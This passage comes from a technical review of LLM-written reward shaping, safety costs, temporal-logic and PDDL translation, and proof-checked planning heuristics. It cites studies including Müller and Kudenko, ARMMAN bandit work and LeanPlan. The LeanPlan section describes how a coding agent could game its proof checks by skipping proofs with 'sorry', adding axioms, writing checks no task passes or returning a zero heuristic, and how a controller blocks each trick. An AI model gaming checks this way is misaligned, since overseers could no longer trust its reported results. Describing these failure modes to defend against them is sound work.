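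Huang and colleagues also write the language reward as a difference of potentials and conclude that, in theory, it does not change which policy is best. But any sequence of rewards can be written this way if the potential may depend on the history. The final potential then includes all the rewards, which violates the condition that it be zero.

### Judgments turned into potentials

A direct way to test the value of the potential form is to use the same model judgments once as a potential and once as a reward added directly to the task reward. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, came close to this with simulated robot arms. A vision-language model received pairs of camera images and a short description of the goal, and chose the image that showed more progress. A network learned a score from these choices, and a fixed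 function mapped the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, with the potential set to zero at terminal states. For comparison, Müller and Kudenko used an existing method, RL-VLM-F, to learn a score from a vision-language model's choices in much the same way, and added that score directly to the task reward.

The task reward was 1 for every step on which the object was in its goal position, and every method was judged by its discounted return on this reward alone. Over five runs per method, the potentials sped up learning compared with the task reward alone in all five main tasks. Adding the score directly worked about as well for opening a window and a microwave, but it interfered with learning a good policy for pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. The two terms also differ in size, since a score added at every step accumulates while differences of scores largely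 cancel. A smaller weight on the direct score might have done less harm, but finding that weight takes a search, whereas the potentials leave the best policy unchanged at any weight.

The method's handling of shaping rewards mostly meets the theorem's conditions. Each time the network changes, the method recomputes the shaping rewards of stored steps with the new potential, which is the valid option of the two that Bahrpeyma distinguishes. Every episode ends at a step limit, so the final potential has to be zero. If the code did not set it to zero, the leftover term in the 280-step kitchen tasks would be at most 0.9 × 0.99²⁸⁰, or about 0.05, with a discount factor of 0.99. This is small compared with the reward of 1 per step for staying at the goal.

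The vision models judged image pairs poorly. In a test on 10,000 pairs per task, their accuracy ranged from 48% to 75%, while always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. In the window task, the model chose the second image in 94% of comparisons, even though the test included both orders of every pair. In the drawer-opening and door-opening tasks, accuracy was at chance level, and the potentials improved only slightly on the task reward alone.

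Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision model with a program that always gave the wrong answer. Over 20 runs on the door task, agents trained with this program tended to learn more slowly at first than agents without shaping, but they still learned to open the door and eventually outperformed them. This agrees with the theory that a potential pointing away from the goal should leave the best policy unchanged. It is less clear why the agents ended up ahead, though Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected shaping made them explore more.

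Restricting the form slows learning. A hand-written reward can give the robot credit directly for moving its gripper to the handle, and has access to exact positions from the first step. The potentials have to be learned during training, and learning with them was generally slower than with hand-written rewards. The button task was an exception, because the hand-written reward led to worse policies there. In the kitchen tasks, learning with potentials was slower and less reliable than in the simpler scenes.

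### Who gets the phone call

The added rewards discussed so far were meant to help an agent reach a fixed goal. In some applications, the LLM's reward is meant to change the goal, and it determines who receives help. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends automated health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Its staff can phone only a few of them each week to encourage them to keep listening. Planners model the choice of whom to call as a restless bandit, a collection of small MDPs, called arms, whose states keep changing whether or not the planner acts on them. Each woman is an arm with two states, engaged and not engaged, and the default reward is 1 for each week in which she is engaged.

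In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro turn requests, such as giving priority to older mothers, into reward programs. The system trained a policy on each program, simulated the outcome, and asked the LLM which program best fitted the request. A person had separately written the intended reward for each of 16 requests. On a scale where random calls score 0 and a policy trained on the intended reward scores 1, the default reward averaged 0.57. The LLM's first attempts averaged 0.87, and its revisions after simulation averaged 0.93.

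The simulations couldn't resolve ambiguity in a request. One request concerned "technically challenged" mothers, and the intended reward favoured women who used a husband's or family phone. In one example, the LLM's revised program favoured only women who used a husband's phone and had enrolled through certain organisations. The LLM judged the simulated outcome against the same ambiguous wording, so it had no information that would reveal the error.

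*Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer et al., 2024) used the same kind of data with a different planner, the Whittle index policy. Each woman's index is the hypothetical subsidy m, received for every week the planner doesn't call her, that would make calling and not calling her equally good. The planner can call 210 of the 2,100 women each week, and it calls those with the highest indices.

If the LLM doubles a woman's reward, her index doubles too. Suppose one call is left and two women have indices of 0.2 and 0.3 under the default reward, so the second gets the call. If the LLM doubles the reward for low-income women and only the first has a low income, her index rises to 0.4 and she gets the call instead. The limit of 210 calls holds under any reward because the planner's code counts the calls, so when a new reward gives one woman a call, another woman loses one.

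The index policy depends on a property called indexability. As the subsidy m rises, the set of states in which not calling is best must only grow. An LLM-written reward can't break this for a two-state arm. Let p_sa be the probability that a woman is engaged next week if she is in state s now (1 for engaged, 0 for not) and the planner takes action a (1 for a call, 0 for none). Let D(m) be how much more it is worth to start engaged than not engaged. Not calling is best in state s when

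m ≥ γ (p_s1 − p_s0) D(m).

The reward affects the level of D, but the slope of D depends only on the probabilities and γ as long as the best policy stays the same. For example, if the best policy calls only women who are not engaged, D rises with slope 1/(1 − γ(p₁₀ − p₀₁)). For s = 0, the right-hand side then rises more slowly than m, because γ(p₁₀ − p₀₀) is below 1. The other cases are similar, so once not calling becomes best, it stays best at every higher subsidy.

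Indexability doesn't guarantee that the index policy is optimal. Verma and colleagues use the policy because solving the whole problem exactly is computationally intractable. Richard Weber and Gideon Weiss proved in 1990 that the index policy approaches the best long-run average reward as the number of identical arms grows, with a fixed fraction selected. Besides indexability, their theorem requires that the population settle into a single equilibrium under the policy. The reward can affect whether this second condition holds, because it determines the order in which the planner chooses arms. The theorem doesn't cover a 12-week programme for 2,100 different women, so the policy had no exact optimality guarantee even under the default reward, before the LLM changed it.

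In one case, an LLM asked to prioritise women with low incomes chose a reward that raised their engagement but lowered that of highly educated women, whom the request didn't mention. Verma and colleagues also tested 12 requests that each named two groups. When the LLM chose the reward, the changes in the two groups' engagement added up to an average gain of 6.2%. But the group that did worse ended up 5.3% below its engagement under the default reward, even though the request had asked to prioritise it.

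The proposed remedy takes the final choice away from the LLM, which still writes 20 candidate programs. Ordinary code then simulates each program, scores it separately for every part of the request, and picks one using a rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine conflicting preferences. Picking the program with the highest total score gave a summed gain of 21.5% and a gain of 2.2% for the worse-off group. Picking the one with the highest minimum score gave gains of 11.5% and 2.1%, respectively. On fully synthetic data, the worse-off group still lost 2.3% under the first rule and 1.2% under the second.

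The same approach reduced side effects on groups defined by other features. Verma and colleagues measured these side effects by how far the distribution of engagement moved from the default.

| Who chooses, and on what basis | Summed gain for prioritised groups | Unintended shift |
|---|---|---|
| LLM, priorities only | 6.8% | 0.302 |
| LLM, also told to avoid shifts | −0.3% | 0.276 |
| Scoring code, priorities only | 13.1% | 0.316 |
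| Scoring code, with a score for shifts | 15.4% | 0.099 |

Telling the LLM to avoid side effects barely reduced them and eliminated the benefit. Scoring side effects in code reduced them by about two thirds.

By a theorem, if every score is within a factor α of its true value, this selection step chooses a candidate with at least α² of the best candidate's welfare, or 81% when α is 0.9. The proof requires positive scores, but the simulation-based scores are relative changes from the default, so a candidate that harms a group has a negative score and the theorem doesn't cover it. The scores also depend on reward programs that the LLM wrote for each part of the request, so they would be distorted if the LLM misread a part.

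Both studies used only simulations. ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate their effect reliably, so Verma and colleagues simulated it. Their results show that an LLM's choice of reward can harm a group it was supposed to help, but the percentages don't predict outcomes for real mothers.

### Costs written by an LLM

A safety cost written by an LLM should be judged by how often the trained policy breaks the original constraint. In *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024), an LLM writes several cost functions to supplement hand-written ones. A person rejects any that clearly contradict the safety requirement. The framework adds the cost to the reward as a penalty, trains policies briefly, scores them, and combines the cost functions into a sum weighted by those scores.

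This makes the cost a fixed penalty, with no multiplier to enforce a budget, and averaging can weaken the penalty further. In the earlier example, policy B had a return 2 higher than policy A's and a cost 1 unit higher, so the penalty per unit had to exceed 2. Suppose one LLM-written function assigns a penalty of 3 to the hazard, another assigns none, and both have weight 0.5. The combined penalty is 1.5, so training selects policy B, which exceeds the budget of 0.

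The paper gives a score that could catch this. It equals the policy's return if the policy's cost is within budget and a large negative number otherwise. If computed with the original cost, it would reject policy B whatever reward or penalty the LLM had written. But the framework also has the LLM write the scoring function, to save design work. *Eureka* avoided this weakness by taking its score from the task. The framework also scores policies after brief training, and a policy that is within budget then may exceed it later. *E2CFD* reports better performance than conventional safe-learning algorithms, but an advantage on an LLM-written score would not show that the policies met the original limit.

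*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* addresses a harder case, in which the agent learns from recorded data with few or no accidents. Such data can contain states that look safe only because somebody intervened in time, such as a car at speed 4 that is 5 cells from the cliff. The method learns a model of the dynamics from the recordings and simulates what would have happened next. An LLM-written cost function labels the simulated states, and the method keeps only the runs that contain a labeled violation.

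One of the paper's theorems guarantees that every doomed state receives a positive danger value. The theorem assumes that every such state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps whatever the agent does, and that the learned models always include the true next state. The guarantee also depends on the cost function. If the LLM's program doesn't classify going over the edge as a violation, the method treats the simulated crash as an ordinary run and discards it.

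To guard against this, the method tests the program on up to 100 known unsafe examples, though it may have none. The program must flag all of them, and the share of safe data it flags must fall within a set range. If the LLM runs out of attempts, the method accepts the program with the highest accuracy on the unsafe examples, even if that is below 100%. A program that flags all 100 could still miss up to about 3% of similar states, by the same calculation as for reward programs. That figure is optimistic if the LLM revised its program after failing on the same examples.

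The paper reports fewer constraint violations in simulated robot tasks and improvements of more than 400% in safety performance. A relative figure doesn't show how many violations remain, since a fall from 50 to 10 and a fall from 5 to 1 are the same relative improvement. The stated constraint is a total cost of zero, so even one remaining violation under the original cost breaks it.

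## Experiments with LLM-written specifications and models

If a cost program misses a hazard, a trained policy can violate the original limit. A mistranslated rule can cause the same failure with a shield, a model checker or a planner, but the result then comes with a valid proof about the wrong rule.

### One requirement, three formulas

Take the requirement "when the alarm sounds, the door must stay locked unless a guard resets the alarm". An LLM might translate it into LTL in any of these ways:

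A: always (alarm and not reset → locked)

B: always (alarm → (locked W reset))

C: always (alarm → (locked U reset))

W and U both mean "until". With W, the weak version, the door stays locked until a reset, or forever if no reset comes. U, the strong version, also requires a reset to happen eventually. B is the natural reading of the requirement.

| Run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at step 1, reset at step 3, door opens at step 3 | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
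| Alarm at step 1 only, no reset, door opens at step 2 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Alarm at step 1 only, no reset, door stays locked forever | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

Formula A constrains the door only while the alarm is sounding, although its reading of "unless" as "if not" sounds right. A shield computed from A would let the door open at step 2, and its log would show no violation. Formula C is too strict. No door controller can make a guard appear, so synthesis software would report that C is unrealizable, and an engineer would probably find the mistake. All three formulas give the same result on an ordinary test like the first run.

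*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a real aerospace requirement on which GPT-4o made mistake A. A navigation system with two inertial modules had to use a weighted average of their angles unless it switched to one module or regained its GPS signal. GPT-4o turned both exceptions into negated conditions. The experts' reference formula uses the strong until, as C does, so a flight on which both modules work and GPS never returns would violate it. Accuracy figures for translation usually measure agreement with such a reference, which can also be wrong.

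### Valid syntax and correct meaning

A parser can check whether a formula is well-formed. To test whether the formula has the intended meaning, researchers compare it with a reference formula, either by expert judgment or with software that checks whether the two accept exactly the same runs.

In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 180,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. Ma and colleagues collected 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) used 70 common requirements to test open models small enough to run on an organisation's own machines.

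| Test set and translator | Well-formed | Right in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fields, NeuroNL2LTL | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| 13 fields, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| 13 fields, GPT-4o with five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| Aerospace, GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 89.3% | 43.8% |
| Aerospace, GPT-4o with an intermediate tree | 100% | 88.4% |
| Common requirements, Qwen2.5-14B in LTLGuard | 97.1% | 78.6% |

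The general-purpose models in this table date from 2024, so their scores don't show how current models perform. On the 13-field test, they often used proposition names that weren't in the supplied list, but software can reject such formulas immediately.

NeuroNL2LTL also rejects any formula that no run satisfies or that every run satisfies. About 86% of its outputs pass these checks, but only 27.8% of all outputs have the right meaning, so fewer than a third of the formulas that pass are correct. Formula A would pass. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that passed. In 41% the operators had the wrong scope, for example (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r), and in 28% until was confused with a related operator.

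Forcing an LLM to write valid syntax can make matters worse, because formulas that a parser would have rejected may be replaced by well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning. Andresel and colleagues put the LTL grammar in the prompt and blocked any output that would break it. For the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo, this raised the share of well-formed formulas from 51.4% to 85.7%, but the share with the right meaning fell from 31.4% to 27.1%. Formulas that were well-formed but wrong therefore rose from 20% to 58.6% of the total. Adding worked examples similar to each requirement then raised the share of correct formulas to 67.1%.

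The intermediate tree in the aerospace study helped for a different reason. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o identified 98.5% of the basic statements, such as "GPS restored", but combined them wrongly. Ma and colleagues had it break each sentence into a tree of nested layers, then used a fixed program to convert the tree to LTL. Most of the remaining errors came from vague wording. For "as soon as possible", the LLM wrote "eventually" where the experts wanted "at the next step".

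### Why the scores differ so much

The difficulty of the text is part of the explanation. The aerospace requirements were longer than the academic ones (an average of 43.7 tokens against 15.3) and more often had at least two layers of nesting (63% against 10%). An existing method, NL2TL, scored about 96% on the academic sets and 65% on the aerospace set.

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, in the first half of 2026. They generated 1,475 random formulas, described each in English by fixed rules, and had three LLMs paraphrase the descriptions. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69.0% correctly, GPT-5.5 66.8% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 46.7%. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew and their temporal operators nested more deeply. Accuracies of 95% to 100% had been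 reported on an earlier benchmark built from 43 formula templates, but the models in this study scored only 67% to 76% on its requirements. Random formulas are probably stranger than most real requirements, and labs have since released stronger models, so current systems may well do better in practice.

Faulty questions also lower scores. Bayat and colleagues reviewed the paraphrases that every model had failed and rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about 10 percentage points. A paraphrase with a changed meaning could still have gone unreviewed if one model matched the reference.

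An English requirement can have more than one plausible formal reading. In "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually", the condition could mean that both a and b are false or that at least one is. On a set of 36 hard requirements that includes this sentence, LTLGuard scored 50% when only the official reading counted and 64% when other plausible readings also counted. With stored examples whose structure matched 15 of the 36 requirements, the scores rose to 75% and 78%. In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found 114 instructions in their benchmark that appear more than once with conflicting reference formulas, so a translator that gives one formula per instruction cannot match all the references.

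Studies also differ in how many attempts they allow. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, collected five translations of each of 15 requirements from six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and concluded that the models are becoming viable assistants for engineers. One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If one of the five translations is correct, pass@1 is 20%, pass@3 is 60% and pass@5 is 100%, but a user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can recognise the correct formula.

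### Planning models that are wrong but solvable

In PDDL, a domain file gives each action's preconditions and effects. A separate problem file gives the objects, initial facts and goal.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, asked 16 LLMs to write 101 domains from English descriptions. The best, DeepSeek-R1, wrote files that ran in 72.3% of cases, or 89.1% after up to three rounds of syntax feedback. Its F1 score for preconditions rose from 57.6 to 65.0 out of 100 with the feedback. F1 combines the share of written preconditions that are correct with the share of correct ones that the LLM wrote. Precondition accuracy therefore improved less than the share of files that ran, and as with LTL grammar, the feedback replaced some visible errors with hidden ones.

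These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and the task was deliberately hard because the descriptions explained each action but left the LLMs to infer its preconditions and effects. Scores rose when the descriptions stated the preconditions and effects. Dantas and colleagues report that, on another benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of LLM translations into PDDL had the right meaning.

Most of the errors that Hu and colleagues found by hand were missing preconditions or effects. A planner can't detect a missing precondition, because every plan that is valid in the correct model stays valid without it, so the omission never makes the planner fail. The omission can only add plans, and one of these may rank above every plan that is valid in the correct model. The planner may then correctly prove that a plan is optimal in the written model when nobody can carry it out.

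| Error in the model | What the planner does | When the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| A needed fact or effect is missing | Often finds no plan | During planning |
| A precondition is missing | Finds a plan that may be illegal in reality | During execution |
| An invented fact, such as a road that doesn't exist | Finds a plan that may rely on it | During execution |
| Part of the goal is missing | Finds a plan for an easier task | When someone compares the result with the request |

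In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the LLM writes only the problem file. Without extra training, Llama 3.1-8B wrote files that parsed in 76.3% of cases, but the planner could solve only 9.7% of those. Training on examples raised these figures to 85.7% and 80.1%. The system sends the planner's error messages back to the LLM only when parsing or planning fails. If the LLM leaves out a road that a delivery needs, the planner finds no route and the LLM can repair the file. An invented road triggers no repair because planning succeeds.

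If a delivery really is impossible, the same feedback could even cause an error, because the loop keeps asking the LLM for edits until the file has a solution. The tests couldn't detect this because they included only solvable tasks.

Running the plan can catch some of these errors. In *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments*, Gong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran each plan in a text-based simulator and returned any failure to the LLM, such as an attempt to walk through an unopened door. With feedback from both the planner and the simulator, OpenAI's o3-mini found a hidden coin in 86% of trials and completed household tasks in 38%. With an earlier version of the method that used neither kind of feedback, the rates were 49% and 3%.

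After a failed plan, the simulator returned to its earlier state, which a real kitchen or warehouse can't do. The simulator also has to enforce the relevant rule and report why the plan failed. It would never report an error because the LLM had left "turn off the stove" out of the goal.

### How errors add up

A real specification has many rules. If an LLM translates each of 20 rules correctly with probability 0.9, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

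0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Each rule would need about a 99.7% chance of being right to give a 95% chance that all are right. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 69% on random formulas, and at that rate even five rules would all be right only 16% of the time.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since an LLM that misreads one "unless" will tend to misread the next. If mistakes cluster this way, a fully correct set is more likely than 12%. From the average accuracy alone, we can infer only that the chance of a fully correct set is between 0 and 90%.

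If one of 20 formulas is wrong, a shield for their conjunction still enforces the 19 correct ones, provided that some controller can satisfy all 20 together. But the designer usually doesn't know which formula is wrong.

### Consistency checks

A solver can check whether any run satisfies all the formulas at once. Andresel and colleagues gave LTLGuard three contradictory requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. When they reworded the second as "no request shall be granted", the LLM translated it as "there is never a request". The solver found that this contradicted the third requirement, which exposed the mistranslation.

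A wrong formula contradicts another rule only by chance. Formula A is weaker than B, so replacing B with A can never create a contradiction. A translation error can also hide a contradiction. With "requests are never granted" as the second requirement, one version of LTLGuard translated all three requirements correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". A run then has to satisfy only one of them, so the solver finds no conflict.

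### Asking the user

Users know what they meant, but many can't read LTL. Bayat and colleagues therefore use fixed rules to translate the LLM's formula back into English, and ask the user to confirm the translation before they compute a controller. Because no LLM is involved in translating back, this step can't repeat the LLM's original misunderstanding. But the English can still be hard to judge. For example, Formula A becomes roughly "always, if alarm holds and reset does not hold, then locked holds", which many people would accept as a clumsy version of the original.

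Expert users can correct many translation errors. On the 36 hard requirements, nl2spec, an interactive tool from 2023, raised the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex model from 44% to 86% when a user could edit the translation of individual phrases. GPT-3.5 reached only 58% with the same kind of help. In the aerospace study, experts viewed the intermediate trees as diagrams and fixed all 13 wrong formulas within 10 minutes. However, that study had reference formulas for comparison, while a user with a new requirement has to find the errors before fixing them.

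Asking the user about a run may be easier than asking about a formula. If an LLM proposes both A and B, software can search for a run that satisfies A but not B, such as the second run in the table. The user then answers a concrete question: "The alarm sounds, nobody resets it, and the door opens one step later. Is that allowed?" Andresel and colleagues describe a tool for writing runtime monitors, LLMon, that uses such distinguishing runs. The method works only if the right formula is among the candidates. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time intervals to LTL, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when repeated attempts agreed, and in those cases there would be no rival formula to compare.

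### Declining to answer

Wang and colleagues' system, SCP-NL2TL, withholds translations that look unreliable. It gives each translation a suspicion score with two parts. For the first, an LLM translates the formula back into English and another LLM compares the result with the original instruction. For the second, the system translates the instruction five times and measures how much the formulas disagree. On LTL, the combined score was higher for a wrong translation than for a right one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

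The system then needs a cutoff, which it takes from n calibration examples whose correct formulas are known. It picks the highest cutoff for which

(number of wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the permitted risk. With 200 examples and α = 0.10, the cutoff may let through at most 19 wrong translations. By a theorem from conformal risk control, a branch of statistics, a new instruction then satisfies

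P(the system accepts the translation and it is wrong) ≤ α.

The probability is an average over random draws of the calibration examples and the new instruction, so a particular calibration set can do worse. The theorem also requires the calibration examples and the new instruction to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source.

With α = 0.10, more than 10% of the accepted formulas can be wrong, because the guarantee limits wrong acceptances as a share of all translations. On STL, GPT-5.2 got 48% of translations wrong, and the system accepted 34.7% of all translations. The guarantee therefore allows up to 0.10/0.347, or 29%, of the accepted formulas to be wrong. A system that accepted translations at random could also meet the limit by accepting about 21% of them, and nearly half of those would be wrong. The theorem holds for any score, and a better score only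 lets the system accept more translations.

On LTL, GPT-5.2 was wrong in 50% to 65% of cases, depending on how many propositions the formula contained. With all the LTL examples in one calibration set, no cutoff met the 10% limit, so the system declined every instruction. When examples were grouped by number of propositions and each group was calibrated separately, the system could accept some instructions in the group with the most propositions, even at a 5% limit.

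When Wang and colleagues calibrated the system on one group of STL formulas and tested it on another, the rate of accepted errors reached 15.1%, above the 10% limit. A filter for unfamiliar instructions did not reduce the rate in that test, but it did in the five other tests of this kind.

A set of 20 rules needs a much stricter limit for each rule. To keep the chance of accepting any wrong rule at or below 5%, a designer could set α = 0.0025 for each one, since 20 × 0.0025 = 0.05. This requires at least 399 calibration examples, and with exactly 399, the cutoff must reject every wrong example.

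A translation counts as wrong here if it differs from the reference formula. The guarantee therefore still holds if the people who write the calibration formulas use strong until where they mean weak until, even though the system then learns to accept translations that repeat their mistake.

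## Experiments in which a checker must accept what the LLM writes

A checker can verify a proof that a heuristic never overestimates, although no program can prove that a formula matches what its author meant. Several recent systems therefore let an LLM write freely but use only what a checker accepts.

Corrêa and colleagues provide a comparison, because nobody proved anything about the heuristics they tested. For each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, they had LLMs write 25 Python heuristics and kept the one that solved the most training tasks. The prompt told the LLM that the heuristic need not be admissible. Greedy best-first search solved 373 of 720 test tasks with DeepSeek R1's heuristics and 243 with h^FF, a standard heuristic that works in any domain. The plans are valid, but nothing limits their cost. About 8.5% of DeepSeek R1's heuristics crashed on every training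 task, as did 64.5% of those by a much smaller model. These crashes were easy to detect, and the selection step discarded those heuristics.

### How LeanPlan accepts a heuristic

Pereira and colleagues published LeanPlan in October 2026 to get optimal plans from LLM-written heuristics. For each domain, a fixed program translates the PDDL actions into Lean, a programming language with a small kernel that checks proofs. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then writes three things:

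- the heuristic, as a Lean program;
- yes-or-no checks on a task's objects, initial state and goal;
- a proof that, in any task that passes the checks, the heuristic is 0 at every reachable goal state and consistent on every action from a reachable state.

Together, these two conditions ensure that A* returns an optimal plan. The proof is about the code that the planner compiles and runs, so no separate version could differ from the verified one.

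An agent could meet these requirements in useless ways. Lean has commands, such as "sorry", that let a user skip a proof, and a new axiom can assert the desired result. If no task could pass the checks, the theorem would be vacuously true. A heuristic that returns 0 everywhere is admissible but gives the search no guidance.

A controller program blocks all of these by rejecting files that skip a proof or declare an axiom, rebuilding everything, and confirming that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms. The checks must accept every training task. A* with the new heuristic must also solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve.

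The agent averaged 70 minutes and $17 per domain and tried about ten versions of each heuristic. Once the controller accepts a heuristic, LeanPlan uses it on new tasks without calling an LLM or constructing another proof.

Some parts of a heuristic need no correctness proof. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the heuristic uses tables of distances that a search algorithm computes. LeanPlan checks each finished table instead of proving the algorithm correct. The table must have the properties that the heuristic's proof needs, such as distances that fall by at most one per move, and LeanPlan substitutes a table of zeros if the check fails.

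### A heuristic for a lift

In the Miconic domain, a lift carries passengers to their floors. One action moves the lift to any other floor, another boards a passenger, and a third lets a passenger out. The LLM's heuristic is

h = 2W + R + F.

W is the number of undelivered passengers waiting, and R is the number aboard. F is the number of distinct floors, other than the lift's current one, where one of these passengers must get on or off.

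Suppose the lift is at floor 1 and one passenger is waiting at floor 2 to go to floor 3.

| State | W | R | F | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| After moving to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After boarding | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After moving to floor 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After the passenger leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Here h is exact. If a second passenger is waiting to go from floor 3 to floor 2, h is 6 at the start, but the shortest plan has 7 actions, because the lift has to visit one of the two floors twice and F counts that floor only once.

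The proof of consistency must show that no action lowers h by more than 1. A move reaches only one floor, so it removes at most one floor from F. Boarding lowers W by 1 and raises R by 1, so 2W + R falls by exactly 1. Boarding doesn't change F, because F leaves out the current floor. Letting a passenger out lowers only R, by 1, because F again leaves out the current floor.

This argument relies on facts that PDDL doesn't enforce. Suppose a task file lists both floor 2 and floor 3 as destinations of a passenger who is aboard at floor 1. Delivering the passenger takes only two actions, a move and an exit, but the formula gives 1 + 2 = 3, an overestimate. The Miconic checks therefore require a single destination for each passenger, and LeanPlan does not use the heuristic on a task that fails any check.

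The same kind of check revealed the faulty competition task, in which a floor tile was both clear and occupied. The task comes from Floortile, a domain in which robots paint a floor, and the heuristic's checks require that no occupied tile is clear. Pereira and colleagues reported the error to the organisers, and the benchmark now contains a corrected file.

### Results, and what LeanPlan doesn't certify

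The agent produced an accepted heuristic and proof for all 13 domains. Three of the domains were new, so the LLM couldn't have seen them in public training data. Each planner had 300 seconds per test task.

| Test tasks | Total | LeanPlan solved | Scorpion solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten competition domains | 900 | 281 | 221 |
| Spanner, one of the ten | 90 | 72 | 30 |
| Three new domains | 270 | 67 | 51 |

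Much of LeanPlan's lead comes from the Spanner domain, in which a worker on a one-way path must collect enough single-use spanners. The LLM's heuristic detects when too few spanners remain within reach. Without Spanner, LeanPlan leads 209 to 191 on the competition set. Scorpion leads in four competition domains, including Miconic (40 to 37).

The proof matters most on large tasks, because tests on small tasks can't show that a heuristic stays admissible as tasks grow. On the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, LeanPlan solved 53 and Scorpion solved 13.

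Pereira and colleagues ran the agent only once per domain. By the calculation used earlier for reward programs, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 21%. But a failure here would be obvious, because the controller would reject the heuristic and the designer would have to use another one.

Planners still solve fewer tasks when they must guarantee an optimal plan. On the eight domains that both studies used, LeanPlan solved 227 tasks, compared with 373 for the unproved heuristics of Corrêa and colleagues. The studies used different LLMs, planners and time limits, but proving that a plan is optimal generally takes far more search than finding any plan.

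The checks rejected only 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, a new domain about moving water between tanks. Scorpion solved one of the three. A more varied training set might have led the agent to a heuristic with weaker assumptions.

LeanPlan doesn't certify that a state is a dead end or that a task is unsolvable. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so they use a bound of 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) in place of infinity, and the planner discards any state whose value reaches it. The proof shows that any plan from such a state would cost at least the bound, but it doesn't rule out such a plan. So when LeanPlan runs out of states, it reports only that it found no plan. Any plan it returns that costs less than the bound is optimal.

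Users still have to trust Lean's kernel, compiler and runtime, the code that reads PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. LeanPlan supports only a basic form of PDDL in which every action costs 1.

### Heuristics that are admissible by construction

*LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026) avoids a separate proof for each heuristic by restricting what the LLM decides. The LLM writes a program that chooses sets of facts, called patterns. For each pattern, the planner ignores all other facts and computes exact distances to the goal in the simplified task. Ignoring facts can remove obstacles but never add any, so these distances never overestimate the true distances, whichever facts the program chooses. The guarantee in potential-based shaping likewise comes from the form of the LLM's contribution, not its quality.

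Adding the estimates from several patterns can give a total above the true cost. In the lift example with two passengers, a pattern that keeps only the lift and one passenger gives an estimate of 4 for each passenger. The sum, 8, is more than the true cost of 7 because both patterns count the lift's moves. The planner therefore divides the cost of each action among the patterns. If the first pattern receives the full cost of every move, the second counts only boarding and leaving, and the sum is 4 + 2 = 6.

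The software checks only that the program returns at most 20 patterns, each with at most 5 million states. Any output that passes keeps the heuristic admissible, provided that the planner's own code, which has no machine-checked proof, builds the simplified tasks and divides the costs correctly.

The LLM's patterns solved 61 of 210 test tasks. The best standard method, which systematically generates patterns of up to three facts, solved 75. The whole gap comes from the Miconic domain, where the LLM's patterns solved 4 tasks and the standard method solved 20. On the other six domains, the LLM's patterns solved 57 and the standard method 55. When Phung and colleagues replaced the non-goal facts in each pattern with random ones, the total fell to 41, so the LLM's choices improved the search, although the guarantee didn't depend on them.

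### Reward trees tested by a solver

Unlike a heuristic, a reward program has no single clear property to prove, so the designers of a checker have to decide what to require of the program. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed template, a behaviour tree that divides a task into subtasks. For each subtask, ChatGPT-5 writes a formula for when the subtask is complete, a formula for when the agent is near the relevant object, and two lists of permitted actions, one for approaching the object and one for handling it. The tree rewards the agent when a formula becomes true and penalises it when the formula becomes false again.

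The solver Z3 then tests the formulas on a symbolic model of the environment. It searches all runs of 25 steps for one that completes the task but never completes some subtask, or one that completes a subtask even though the agent was not near the object just before. It must also find runs in which each formula stays false, which rules out formulas that are always true. Finally, it looks for successful runs in which completed subtasks stay complete.

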